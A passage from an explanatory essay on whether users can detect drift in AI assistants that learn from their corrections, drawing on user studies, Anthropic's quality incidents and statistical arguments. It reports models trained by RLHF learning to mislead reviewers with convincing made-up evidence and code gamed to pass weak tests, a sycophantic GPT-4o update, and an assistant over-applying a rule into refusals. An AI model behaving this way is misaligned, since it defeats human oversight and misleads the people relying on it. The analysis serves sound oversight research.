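In their terms, a test is a user's decision that a label is right or wrong, and a failure is a label that the user marks as wrong. If the software retrains the classifier, they count the result as a new program and assume nothing about how the old tests relate to it. A user who wanted to stay sure of her filter would therefore have to keep testing it, and earlier research on spreadsheets suggested that people are willing to judge perhaps fewer than ten cases. The researchers looked for ways to make those few cases count, and proposed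 three rules for choosing which messages to show the user first:

- the messages whose labels the classifier is least confident about;
- the messages least like the examples it learned from, going by the words they contain;
- the messages with the fewest of the 20 words that are most useful for telling the categories apart.

They first tried the rules without people, on newsgroup posts, news stories and emails whose correct labels they already knew. With 5 to 25 tests at a time, all three rules found more failures than random selection. One classifier mislabelled 3.5 per cent of news stories, yet 63 per cent of the tests chosen by the confidence rule exposed a failure. Choosing typical examples of each category, which a person might do without guidance, usually found no more failures than random selection and sometimes found fewer, because even a poor classifier gets typical examples right.

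Forty-eight people, none of them computer science majors, tested a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into cars, motorcycles, computers and religion. Each person used four versions of the testing software, spending ten minutes on each with a new set of 200 posts. The classifier was 85 per cent accurate, so each set contained about 30 failures to find.

| Posts the software recommended | Average failures found, out of 30 |
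|---|---|
| None (the user chose unaided) | 6.5 |
| Those with the least confident labels | 12.2 |
| Those least like the training examples | 10.3 |
| Those with the fewest useful words | 10.0 |

In the three assisted versions, participants made about 55 judgements in ten minutes. The software extended each judgement to similar posts with the same label, raising average coverage to 117 posts. The approvals it added matched the true labels 92 per cent of the time, as often as the participants' own approvals, but the rejections it added were right only 19 per cent of the time.

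People with no training in testing found nearly twice as many failures when the software showed them where to look. Even with the best version, they missed about 18 of the 30. Ten minutes was too short for most people to reach every post, so they may not have seen some of the wrong labels they missed.

The hardest mistakes to find were those the classifier made with high confidence, which Groce and colleagues call surprise failures. One post asked whether anyone knew about a group called Mission Aviation Fellowship, and the classifier confidently filed it under computers. Only 9 of the 24 people who had this post in the confidence version found the error, compared with 19 of 23 in the version that looked for missing words. In the trials without people, the confidence rule did not work at all for the most confident mistakes. The rule based on unfamiliar messages did better than chance on surprise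 failures in three of the six combinations of data and learning method, regardless of the confidence level used to define a surprise failure.

### How far the result carries over to assistants

The researchers designed their software for two jobs: assessing a new classifier, and checking whether it was still reliable after learning more. Their user study covered only the first, but the owner needs the second. The participants also worked through strangers' posts from 1994, and the researchers treated the newsgroup where each post had appeared as the correct answer. The experiment shows that ordinary people can search for errors efficiently, but it doesn't test the special knowledge people have of their own affairs.

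A label is also much easier to check than an email, because there were four possible topics and the evidence for the right one was in the post. A draft email can get the date, price or tone wrong or leave something out, and the evidence needed to check it may be in the courier's system.

Extending one approval to similar cases would be risky for the owner. Two delivery emails can be identical except for the client's name, even though the courier has confirmed only one of the delivery dates. Software that compared their wording would approve the second email because she had approved the first. The confidence rule could also fail her, because an assistant that has learned to sound certain may state the unconfirmed date without warning her that it could be wrong.

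The finding about typical examples is more useful to her. If she spot-checks routine order confirmations, she is checking emails her corrections have already shaped to her liking. She would probably learn more from checking the first message to a new supplier, or from asking the assistant a question that has nothing to do with clients.

### What many users find together

Expert auditors can look only for problems that occur to them. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) reviews cases in which expert audits missed serious faults that ordinary users noticed soon after release, sometimes because the experts lacked the cultural knowledge to recognise them. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) argues that users have an advantage because they encounter a system daily in its real social setting, where norms and habits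 of use change over time. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) reports that several user-led investigations led major technology companies to change an algorithm or stop using it.

In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) tested whether people without technical training could do this deliberately. They built a tool called IndieLabel for auditing Perspective API, a program that publishers use to score how toxic comments are when moderating discussions. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes the procedure. An auditor rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale. In roughly 30 seconds, the tool trains a model to predict how she would rate a much larger collection, then shows where Perspective API's scores differ from those predictions. The auditor explores topics of her choice, selects examples and writes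 a report for the developer. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

The 17 participants found problems that experts had already identified, which is good evidence that the method works. They also found that Perspective API was too lenient with veiled hate and too strict with slurs that marginalised communities have reclaimed, problems that had received little attention. There was no earlier audit to compare these newer findings with, and the participants didn't always agree. Some objected to a slur against people with intellectual disabilities only when a commenter used it as an insult, while others didn't want it in their community at all. The developer would have to choose between these views, because neither was a mistake that a better test could correct.

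The tool can cover a lot because a model guesses most of the auditor's opinions. It also gives her far more structure than she would have when making an ordinary complaint, but *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) still lists how best to support users in this work as an open problem.

### Two faults at Anthropic that users reported first

According to Anthropic, users of Claude began to complain about its answers in early August 2025, but the complaints were hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback. On 5 August, a software fault began sending about 0.8 per cent of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers configured for much longer inputs. Two more faults followed on 25 and 26 August, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. On 29 August, a routine change sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August,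 the first fault affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests.

By late August the complaints were frequent and persistent enough that Anthropic opened an investigation. On 9 September, five weeks after the first fault began, the blogger Willison (2025) wrote that the company had confirmed on its status page that bugs had degraded some answers. Anthropic published its full explanation on 17 September. User complaints about an older model, Opus 3, also led Anthropic to extend one of the fixes to it.

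Anthropic says its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Each fault also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports didn't point to a single cause.

The first fault would have been hard to see in an average anyway. In a benchmark of 500 questions, 0.8 per cent is four questions. Getting all four wrong lowers the score by at most 0.8 points, which is less than the standard error of about 1.8 points for a model that answers 80 per cent correctly. But once a request had reached the wrong server, the follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Some people therefore had long runs of bad answers, which could make the fault obvious to them, while others noticed nothing.

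A similar episode followed in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. On 4 March, Anthropic reduced Claude Code's default amount of reasoning because some users were waiting too long for answers. Users quickly reported that it felt less intelligent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a bug that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning during a session. Willison (2026) reports that this made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between tool uses. The trade publication LeadDev reports that this measurably reduced the quality of Claude's code until Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days later.

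Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to these three changes. It was published by 24 April, about seven weeks after the first change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that each change affected a different part of the traffic at different times, so users reported very different symptoms depending on when and how they used the product.

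Anthropic's tests of the first change had shown slightly worse results on most tasks, but the company considered that acceptable in exchange for faster answers. Many users disagreed. How much quality to give up for speed depends on priorities, so the users' judgment counted for more here than the test score.

The two episodes support only a limited claim, because they became public as a result of the complaints turning out to be justified. They don't show how often users are convinced of a decline that never happened. Also, none of the affected models had changed by learning from users. The faults were in Anthropic's servers, software and settings, and engineers could fix them for everyone. A programmer whose assistant became forgetful in March 2026 could easily have blamed the problem on something he had told it.

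### The trouble with the feedback button

Anthropic says users' reports helped it isolate the 2025 faults, and it asks people to keep using the thumbs-down button. But many people never find such a button or don't know what it does. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (October 2026), Frik, Bernd and colleagues, from universities and the online marketplace eBay, inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that 8 had no way to give feedback on those features. They then had 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, assess some existing feedback tools, and watched 13 eBay users try a prototype.

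Several products hid the feedback button until the user hovered over an answer or held a finger on it, and others put it in a menu. Mobile versions sometimes lacked a button that the web version had. Users who found a button disagreed about whether it referred to the latest answer or to the whole feature. The forms used labels such as "overactive refusal" and "being lazy", and evaluators struggled to tell "irrelevant" from "inaccurate". Some users with a serious problem ignored the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which they took for a simple vote, and looked for another way to report it.

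Two other findings matter more for an assistant that learns. Most of the products didn't indicate what would happen to feedback, including whether it would help train the model for everyone or only adjust the settings of the person who gave it. Users also usually couldn't look up the details of feedback they had already submitted, so the owner can't review her past corrections when she wonders why the emails have changed.

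Feedback on single answers was also much more common than feedback on a whole chat. Single-answer feedback is poorly suited to detecting drift, because each email may be acceptable on its own.

The prototype had labelled thumbs below the answer, a short list of common problems, an optional text box and a link for withdrawing the feedback. Participants said that a tool designed for AI features made them more confident that the company would use their feedback. But Frik and colleagues tested the prototype with imagined problems and a small group of one company's customers, and did not measure whether it helped anyone find more faults. More feedback can also do harm if a developer trains on it carelessly. OpenAI found that a reward signal based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to a sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025.

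### Drift with a single witness

Pooled complaints have an advantage that the owner lacks. Suppose a fault is so subtle that each affected user has only a 2 per cent chance of noticing and reporting it. If *N* users are affected and they act independently, the chance of at least one report is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^N$$

If a fault affects 200 users, the chance that at least one reports it is about 98 per cent. If it affects only one person's assistant, the chance is 2 per cent, and a single report may achieve nothing. Anthropic began its investigation only after the complaints had mounted for weeks. If only the assistant's owner reports that her emails have become too firm, her message looks like any other complaint, and an engineer who tries the same request on a fresh account will see nothing wrong.

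This is a serious objection to relying on users, but drift is less private than it seems, because the same background process writes the memories for every user's assistant. If that process tends to turn a rule about client emails into a rule about everything, the florist will run into the problem too. He told his assistant never to promise a date, and it might then refuse to tell him when his tax return is due. The owner would complain of false certainty and the florist of evasiveness, and somebody would have to recognise that both complaints had the same cause.

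A thumbs-down gives investigators almost none of the information they need to find a rule the assistant applies too broadly. *MonitrLLM* (2026), a system for evaluating language models with communities of users, comes closer because it gathers real conversations and uses each user's purpose and opinion of how well the conversation went as central evidence. Investigators would also need to know what each user had corrected and what the assistant had stored. Users would then have to share much of the private material that relying on their own judgement was supposed to protect.

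Pooling helps least when a single remembered event causes the problem, like the refund that taught a simulated customer-service agent to give money away. No other user's assistant has that event in its memory. The owner's clients might notice that something is wrong, but they have never seen the earlier drafts, so a client who stays at home on Friday for a parcel that doesn't come will probably blame the courier.

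## Can one person tell when the assistant has become less reliable?

The owner can spot a wrong email by comparing a single draft with the facts. For example, she might see that a draft promises delivery on Friday when the courier hasn't promised a date. To notice that wrong emails have become more frequent since the spring, she has to keep count. Even a reliable assistant makes some mistakes, so she can't tell from one more mistake whether anything has changed.

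### How many drafts it takes to see a change

Suppose 2 per cent of the assistant's drafts contained an error in June and 4 per cent do in December. The owner reads ten drafts a day, or 50 in a working week, so on average she should find one error a week in June and two in December. But the weekly count can vary by more than that through chance alone. In June she would find two or more errors in about one week in four, and in December she would find none in about one week in eight.

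To separate the two rates, she has to decide how often she is willing to be wrong. A conventional choice is to accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in return for an 80 per cent chance of catching a real doubling. If she already knows the old error rate, *p*₀, and wants to detect a rise to *p*₁, the number of drafts she has to check is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

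where z_α is 1.645 for the 5 per cent risk and z_β is 0.84 for the 80 per cent chance. With rates of 0.02 and 0.04, *n* comes to about 390, which takes her 39 working days, or nearly eight weeks. Over that many drafts she would expect about 8 errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and she would conclude that the assistant had got worse if she found 13 or more.

Few people keep such a tally. But an impression formed from the same drafts can't be more reliable than the tally, unless the errors look different from earlier ones.

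The calculation also assumes that she notices every error. If she notices only half of them, the error rates she sees are 1 and 2 per cent, and she needs about 790 drafts. Checking that many takes her 79 working days, during which the assistant makes about 32 errors and she misses about 16.

| Change in the true error rate | Drafts to check if she notices every error | Drafts to check if she notices half |
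|---|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | 1,400 | 2,800 |
| 2% to 4% | 390 | 790 |
| 2% to 6% | 120 | 240 |
| 2% to 10% | 36 | 75 |

The formula is rough when it gives small numbers, so the true figures in the last row are somewhat higher. Still, she could detect a fivefold rise within a week or two. She could also detect a new kind of error at once if it had almost never happened before. When Claude began putting Thai characters into English answers in August 2025, one such answer was enough to show that something had gone wrong.

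The owner would probably notice fewer than half of any subtle errors. In the newsgroup experiment by Groce and colleagues, people testing without help found 6.5 of 30 wrong labels, though some of them ran out of time. If the owner notices only one error in ten, detecting a doubling of the error rate from 2 to 4 per cent takes about 4,000 drafts, or 80 working weeks.

Her chance of noticing an error can also change along with the error rate. She asked her assistant to drop its hedges, which she had used to decide which dates to check. If the error rate doubles from 2 to 4 per cent while her chance of noticing an error falls from a half to a quarter, she sees an error rate of 1 per cent both before and after. No amount of checking at that level of attention would reveal the difference. If her chance of noticing fell further, the assistant would seem to be improving.

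Other assumptions in the calculation also make detection look easier than it is. She probably doesn't know the June error rate, because she had no reason to measure it. To estimate it as well, she would need to check about 900 drafts from before the change and another 900 from after it. The formula also assumes a sudden change, but drift is gradual. If the rate climbs steadily from 2 to 4 per cent over her 39 days of checking, the average is only 3 per cent, which takes about 1,400 drafts to detect. Errors will also rise if she gives the assistant harder emails in December than in June, even if the assistant hasn't changed. She could avoid this problem only by repeating a fixed set of test requests.

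### Seeing trends that are not there

The calculation shows how much evidence a user needs, but people may also misread the evidence they have. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) tested whether people could notice a change in a system's accuracy. Its 153 participants saw 90 photographs in three rounds of 30. Boxes marked where a system had supposedly found human faces, and the participants judged whether the system was right.

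The researchers had in fact prepared all the results by hand, with 18 errors for each participant. Over the three rounds, accuracy rose from 70 to 90 per cent for one group, stayed at 80 per cent for another, and fell from 90 to 70 per cent for a third. About half the participants also corrected the boxes, and the researchers told them the system would learn from their corrections between rounds.

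People could tell the direction of the change, but they recognised improvement more readily than decline. On a five-point scale of perceived change, the group with rising accuracy differed from the constant group by 1.37 standard deviations. The group with falling accuracy differed by only 0.50, although errors rose from 3 in the first round to 9 in the last. This decline was probably easier to notice than the owner's change from 2 to 4 per cent, because anyone can see whether a box contains a face and the fall was ten times as large in percentage points.

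People who corrected the boxes also trusted the system less and rated it as less accurate, whether it was improving or declining. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that fixing an error makes it easier to remember. A distrustful user may check more, but her distrust is poor evidence of a decline if she would distrust an improving system too. The participants were also poor judges of what their corrections had achieved. Those who saw the system get worse were not significantly less likely to agree that it used their input correctly than those who saw it improve.

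Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, held accuracy at 80 per cent throughout, but participants still reported trends. In the face task, which now had 107 participants, including some from the earlier study, estimates of accuracy fell between the first round and the last. Estimates rose in two further experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 students, in which the system sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and listed the five words that had counted most. The second text experiment varied the order of the passages, so their order doesn't explain the rise.

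In the text experiments, people saw improvement even when the researchers had given them no hint that the system would change. In the face task, believing that the system was learning did not detectably change their estimates. The researchers think the results differed because the text task is more subjective. A face is either in the box or not, so every error looks like a failure. People can disagree about which words best identify a history text, and participants may gradually have come to accept the system's reasoning. If something similar happened to an assistant's owner over months, the owner's own standards would be changing.

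The evidence for this explanation is limited, because the researchers didn't vary subjectivity directly and only the text system explained its choices. According to the abstract, correcting the boxes lowered trust and perceived accuracy in the face task, but neither effect was statistically significant in the new analysis. The evidence for the false trends is stronger, because the upward one appeared in two separate groups of people. The sessions averaged 11 to 24 minutes, so they show how quickly such an impression can form but not how long it lasts.

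Drafting emails is more like the text task than the face task. The owner reads drafts that combine facts, such as a delivery date, with choices that can be a matter of opinion, such as a greeting. As she gets used to the assistant's style, she could easily feel that the assistant is improving even as its dates become less reliable.

### What one answer suggests about the next

Nobody can check every answer, so people use the answers they have checked to guess how the assistant will do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such guesses. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, in subjects ranging from law to elementary logic.

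For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to the first did not change people's estimates for the second. A statistical model fitted to the responses put the average chance of a revised estimate at 46 per cent after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one. The higher figure for wrong answers is mildly encouraging for oversight, because it suggests that one bad email can make a user look harder at others.

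After a model gets a question wrong, people check its answers more carefully on questions that seem related, but its failures may follow a different pattern. In one study, Llama-2 70B correctly worked out a player's final position in a soccer puzzle, then failed a puzzle with almost the same wording. Seeing the first answer had made people more confident about the second.

An assistant that learns from corrections can fail in equally unexpected places. After finding a wrong delivery date, the owner would probably check other delivery dates. She would have little reason to doubt an answer about her tax return, even though the same line in her profile might have affected both answers.

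Vafa and colleagues compared people's predicted expectations of eight models with the models' actual performance. GPT-4 matched expectations best for users willing to rely on a model whenever success seemed more likely than failure, but worst, by a small margin, for users who insisted on 99 per cent confidence. The larger models got more questions right, but people who saw one of them answer correctly expected too much of it on other questions.

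All eight models are now history, and the ranking says little about current ones. The reasoning behind the comparison still applies. Let *h*(*x* | *f*) be the share of a user's requests that are of kind *x* when she is using model *f*, and let *t* be 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The accuracy she gets in practice is

$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\; t\big(x, f(x)\big)$$

The share *h* depends on the model because people give more work to a model they trust. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user gives it only arithmetic. A second, better model can also do some advanced mathematics but fails at basic calculus. If its user sees the advanced answers, assumes it can do all mathematics, and gives it all her mathematics problems, she will get more wrong answers than the user of the weaker model.

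The same can happen over time with a single assistant. If it handles the owner's emails well all summer, she may let it answer complaints and quote prices. The errors that follow could come from the new tasks, drift, or both, and she can't tell which by counting them.

### How sure the answer sounds

The owner's chance of catching an error depends partly on how the assistant phrases it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's confidence in its answers with the confidence of people who read them. A language model gives each possible answer a probability, and on multiple-choice questions that probability is a reasonable guide to whether the answer is right. Users normally don't see the probability, so they have to judge the answer by its wording.

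In the study, 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers had chosen questions that covered a wide range of model confidence, and the three models were right on 55, 50 and 63 per cent of them. Participants tended to overestimate the accuracy of answers that came with the models' ordinary explanations. The researchers then varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made participants more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

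The same experiments suggest a partial remedy. When explanations sounded unsure where the model's internal probability was low, and sure where it was high, people's estimates came closer to the truth. People also got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which matters more to someone deciding which emails to check. If she only lowered her confidence in every answer by the same amount, she would be less overconfident overall but would have no better idea which answers to doubt.

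The models that Steyvers and colleagues used are old too, but newer ones have a related weakness. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of commercially available models, found that they are still overconfident on average. They are more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. Reasoning models gave more nuanced confidence estimates. So if the owner withdrew her instruction and the assistant began hedging again, the hedges would probably help her, but some would be missing from the difficult emails where she needed them most.

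### When the assistant changes and the user's picture of it does not

With experience, people build a mental model of a system, an idea of where it succeeds and where it fails. The owner may have learned that her assistant handles order confirmations well but makes mistakes when a client has two open orders. Knowing this helps her focus on where errors are likely, but she learned it from an earlier version of the assistant, so it may no longer be accurate.

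Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, built a game to study how an update affects a user's knowledge of when an AI is wrong. Online workers decided whether objects on a simulated assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Players earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice. They could also have the correct answer computed for them, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time at first, so accepting all its advice earned nothing on average. To make money, players had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

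Each game had 150 rounds. After 75, some groups received an update that made Marvin right 85 per cent of the time. The players' results improved only if the update introduced no new kinds of error. Otherwise, they did worse than players whose Marvin never improved, because they had to learn its faults again.

A simplified version of the game shows how a better adviser can lower a player's earnings. Suppose a fifth of the objects are blue squares and Marvin errs on exactly those. A player who knows this has the blue squares computed, which earns nothing, and accepts Marvin's advice on the rest, which earns 4 cents each. She averages 3.2 cents per object. An update then fixes the blue squares but makes Marvin err on red circles, which are 15 per cent of the objects. Until the player notices the change, she keeps having the blue squares computed and accepts bad advice about red circles. She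 gains 4 cents on 65 per cent of the objects and loses 16 on 15 per cent, so her average falls to 0.2 cents.

A player who had learned nothing and accepted everything would go from zero to 1 cent per object, so in this example the update harms only the attentive player.

The game made relearning artificially easy, because players saw the result of every decision immediately and Marvin's faults followed simple, visible rules. The owner may not hear about a wrong date for a week, if at all. On the other hand, the game's update came all at once, while each revision to her assistant's profile may change only a few answers.

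Incompatible updates also arise from ordinary training. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict whether patients would die in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. With one common method, the second model was clearly better overall but was right in only 40 per cent of the cases the first had got right. The longer account, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), reports that developers can make updates more compatible by penalising new errors during training, without giving up the gains in accuracy.

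Update opacity can keep even an attentive user from working out what has changed. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) introduced the term and gave the example of a doctor who enters a patient's symptoms into a diagnostic system and accepts its diagnosis. After an update, she enters the same symptoms for another patient and gets a different diagnosis. The newer diagnosis isn't necessarily better, because an update can improve a model on average and still make it worse for particular cases.

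The doctor needs to know why the system's answer changed, but methods for explaining a model's output describe only the current version. According to Hatherley, this problem is worst for users who knew the old version well and trusted it, since they have the most to unlearn.

Hatherley considers the objection that this holds AI to a double standard, since human experts also change their minds, often without telling anyone. His main reply is that people can ask an expert why her advice has changed. That reply is weaker for a chat assistant than for a diagnostic classifier, because the owner can ask her assistant why its emails have become firmer and get an answer. The answer may even be correct if the cause is a saved note. But if a background process has since rewritten the profile, the assistant can't compare it with the March version unless someone kept a snapshot. He also warns that after-the-fact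 explanations can be reassuring without being accurate, and a fluent assistant could easily give such an explanation.

Hatherley's definition concerned experts and changes to models. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) extends the idea to lay users and to any change in the surrounding system that affects its outputs or how people should interpret them. The paper describes several ways a user can fail to learn what happened. Perhaps nobody recorded the change. If there is a record, the user may not be able to get it in time, or it may be too technical or detailed for her to use. The owner could face all of these problems if the profile has no saved history, only the developer can read the log, and the release notes describe a memory system without mentioning delivery emails.

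Telling users about every change wouldn't help much either. Ferrario and Hatherley argue that this would overload them, but that telling them nothing lets their reasons for trusting the system weaken without their noticing. They propose notifying people only of changes that affect how they should rely on the system. For a personal assistant, that threshold is hard to set for everyone. A developer might reasonably treat the loss of one adverb as trivial because it would be for most users, but it could matter to others.

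### Less checking, or better checking?

Suppose that by December the owner opens only two of the ten drafts her assistant prepares each day. She may have grown complacent. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of checking it carefully, and Hatherley argues that updates may make it worse, since people may assume that the latest version is the best. At two drafts a day, she would take 39 weeks to make the 390 checks needed to detect a doubling of the error rate.

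The other reading is that she has learned where to look. Suppose one email in 25 concerns a delivery the courier hasn't confirmed. In June the assistant stated the date as certain in 1 per cent of these emails, and in December it does so in half of them. That change alone adds about 2 percentage points to the overall error rate, much like the rise from 2 to 4 per cent. But if the owner reads only those emails and rings the courier about each one, she would find two or more errors among five emails only about once in a thousand times at the old rate, compared with about four times in five at the new rate. Five such emails arrive in about two and a half weeks, so she can learn more from checking them than from checking several hundred emails of all kinds.

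The number of drafts she opens is consistent with both readings. She could distinguish them by the error rate among the drafts she doesn't open. A very low rate would mean she is choosing well which drafts to open, but she can't learn that rate without opening some of the others.

After an update, her skill at choosing which emails to check can also mislead her. If she reads only emails to clients with two open orders, because the assistant used to get those wrong, she is like the player who keeps guarding against blue squares. Her checks still suit the assistant as it was in June. An experienced user may then miss the same errors as a complacent one, and may feel surer that she would have noticed them.

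She could guard against this by also reading a few drafts chosen at random, which would include the kinds of email she has stopped opening. A handful may be enough to catch a gross failure. But at five drafts a week, she would need 78 weeks to detect that the overall error rate had doubled, and the background process might have rewritten her profile many times by then.

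## What happens when corrections are both the check and the training signal?

When the owner catches a wrong delivery date and complains, she stops a bad email and gives the assistant something to learn from. How often she has to do this seems like a natural measure of the assistant's progress. If she corrected six emails in every hundred in June and corrects three in December, the assistant appears to be making half as many mistakes.

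### Two ways to halve the corrections

Let *e* be the error rate, the share of answers that are wrong, and let *d* be the detection probability. Suppose for now that she corrects every error she notices and leaves every right answer alone. The rate of corrections, *c*, and the rate of errors that pass unnoticed, *u*, are then

$$c = e\,d \qquad\qquad u = e\,(1-d)$$

If an assistant gets 10 per cent of its answers wrong and each error has a 60 per cent chance of being noticed, users will on average correct 6 errors and miss 4 in every 100 answers.

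| | Error rate | Detection probability | Corrections per 100 answers | Unnoticed errors per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 60% | 6 | 4 |
| The error rate halves | 5% | 60% | 3 | 2 |
| The detection probability halves | 10% | 30% | 3 | 7 |

The owner makes three corrections whether the assistant has halved its errors or halved her chance of noticing them. But if her chance of noticing has halved, more wrong emails reach her clients than before. Adding the two equations gives *u* = *e* − *c*, so she can't use the number of corrections to work out how many errors she has missed unless she knows the error rate from somewhere else.

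An auditor who finds fewer mistakes each year has good evidence that the bookkeeping is improving. The evidence is much weaker if the bookkeeper studies each audit to learn which kinds of mistake the auditor overlooks. Corrections work the same way. They track the error rate as long as *d* stays put, but training on them can change *d* as well. For small changes,

$$\frac{\Delta c}{c} \approx \frac{\Delta e}{e} + \frac{\Delta d}{d}$$

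so lowering *d* by 1 per cent reduces corrections as much as lowering *e* by 1 per cent does. Training that rewards a drop in corrections rewards both equally. In the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, the user's next message supplies the whole training signal, so an error she overlooks leaves no mark against the answer.

People also correct right answers. The owner's first correction was of this kind, because "probably" was accurate and she disliked it. If *f* is the share of right answers that she corrects, the rate of corrections becomes

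$$c = e\,d + (1-e)\,f$$

Training can now also reduce corrections by replacing a right answer that annoys her with a wrong one that she doesn't notice.

### When the error rate falls and when it doesn't

Whether training lowers *e* or *d* depends on which answers are available to the model. This is easiest to see in a standard idealisation of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training a model on people's judgements:

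$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(\beta\, r(x,y)\big)}{Z_\beta(x)}$$

Here π₀ is the probability of answer *y* to request *x* before training, *r* is the reward, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats β as the strength of the training. A larger β moves the model further from where it began and toward answers with a high reward.

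If *r* is 1 when the owner lets an answer pass and 0 when she corrects it, training multiplies the probability of every answer she would let pass by the same factor, whether the answer is right or is an error she would miss. For any request, the ratio of right answers to unnoticed errors therefore doesn't change.

Suppose that every request starts with the same mixture of 90 per cent right answers, 6 per cent errors she catches and 4 per cent errors she misses. If training continues until the corrections disappear, right answers rise to 95.7 per cent and unnoticed errors to 4.3 per cent. The total error rate falls by more than half, while unnoticed errors rise by only 0.3 percentage points.

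Now suppose that the ten errors in every hundred answers all come from requests the assistant can't answer correctly, because they depend on courier records it can't see. It can only give wrong answers to these requests, and training shifts it from wrong answers she would catch to ones she wouldn't. Corrections again fall from 6 to 0, but this time unnoticed errors rise from 4 to 10.

The assistant could correctly say that it doesn't know the date, but the owner has told it to stop saying such things.

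Real training is messier, because what a model learns from one request changes its answers to others. But the two cases help explain why some experiments on training from human judgements have found hidden errors and others have found improvement.

### Reviewers who approved more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment with real people. In one task, the model answered questions about stories averaging about 5,000 tokens. It chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and reviewers had the story and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a short program, and reviewers had ten minutes to judge whether it worked and could run their own tests on it.

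The team trained the story model in two ways, each with a different reward model, which is a model that predicts human ratings. One reward model was built from judgements of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. For programs, the team rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that reviewers mostly wrote a few simple tests.

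Thirty-five reviewers judged the story answers, and ten computing or engineering students judged the programs. None of them knew whether an output came from before or after training. The table counts only questions that the model got wrong both times, so both columns cover the same questions.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training | Detection probability |
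|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 59% → 35% |
| Stories, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 53% → 30% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 70% → 52% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The reviewers spent at least as long checking as before, using the full three minutes on the stories both times and slightly more time on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones. Depending on the set-up, 71 to 90 per cent of reviewers made more mistakes after the model was trained.

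Wen and colleagues read the answers to find out why. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were consistent and used more convincing made-up evidence. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and could pass all of the three to five tests a reviewer had written, while faulty programs from before training typically failed the first test. In one case, the reviewer's tests caught the program written before training, which passed 58.3 per cent of the full set of tests, but missed the one written after training, which passed only 26.8 per cent.

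In the general-preference version, the reviewers did not know the people whose votes shaped the reward. Using different people as reviewers therefore did not make the check independent again, presumably because people tend to overlook the same things.

### A flaw in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work and found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published with the ICLR conference in 2026. During training, the code cut each story to a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o rated between 86 and 88 per cent of the shortened examples as lacking enough information to settle the question. The reward models were not given the story at all, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. After training, the model answered with the same letter about 98 per cent of the time.

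The critics then fixed the general-preference version. They used a newer model, Llama 3.1, gave both it and the reward model the full story, and let Llama reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50. When they kept the newer model but again withheld part of the story, accuracy stayed close to chance.

This fits the two cases above. If a model can't read the story, training can't make its answers more accurate, only more persuasive. Once it can read the story, answering correctly becomes an easier way to earn the reward than persuasion.

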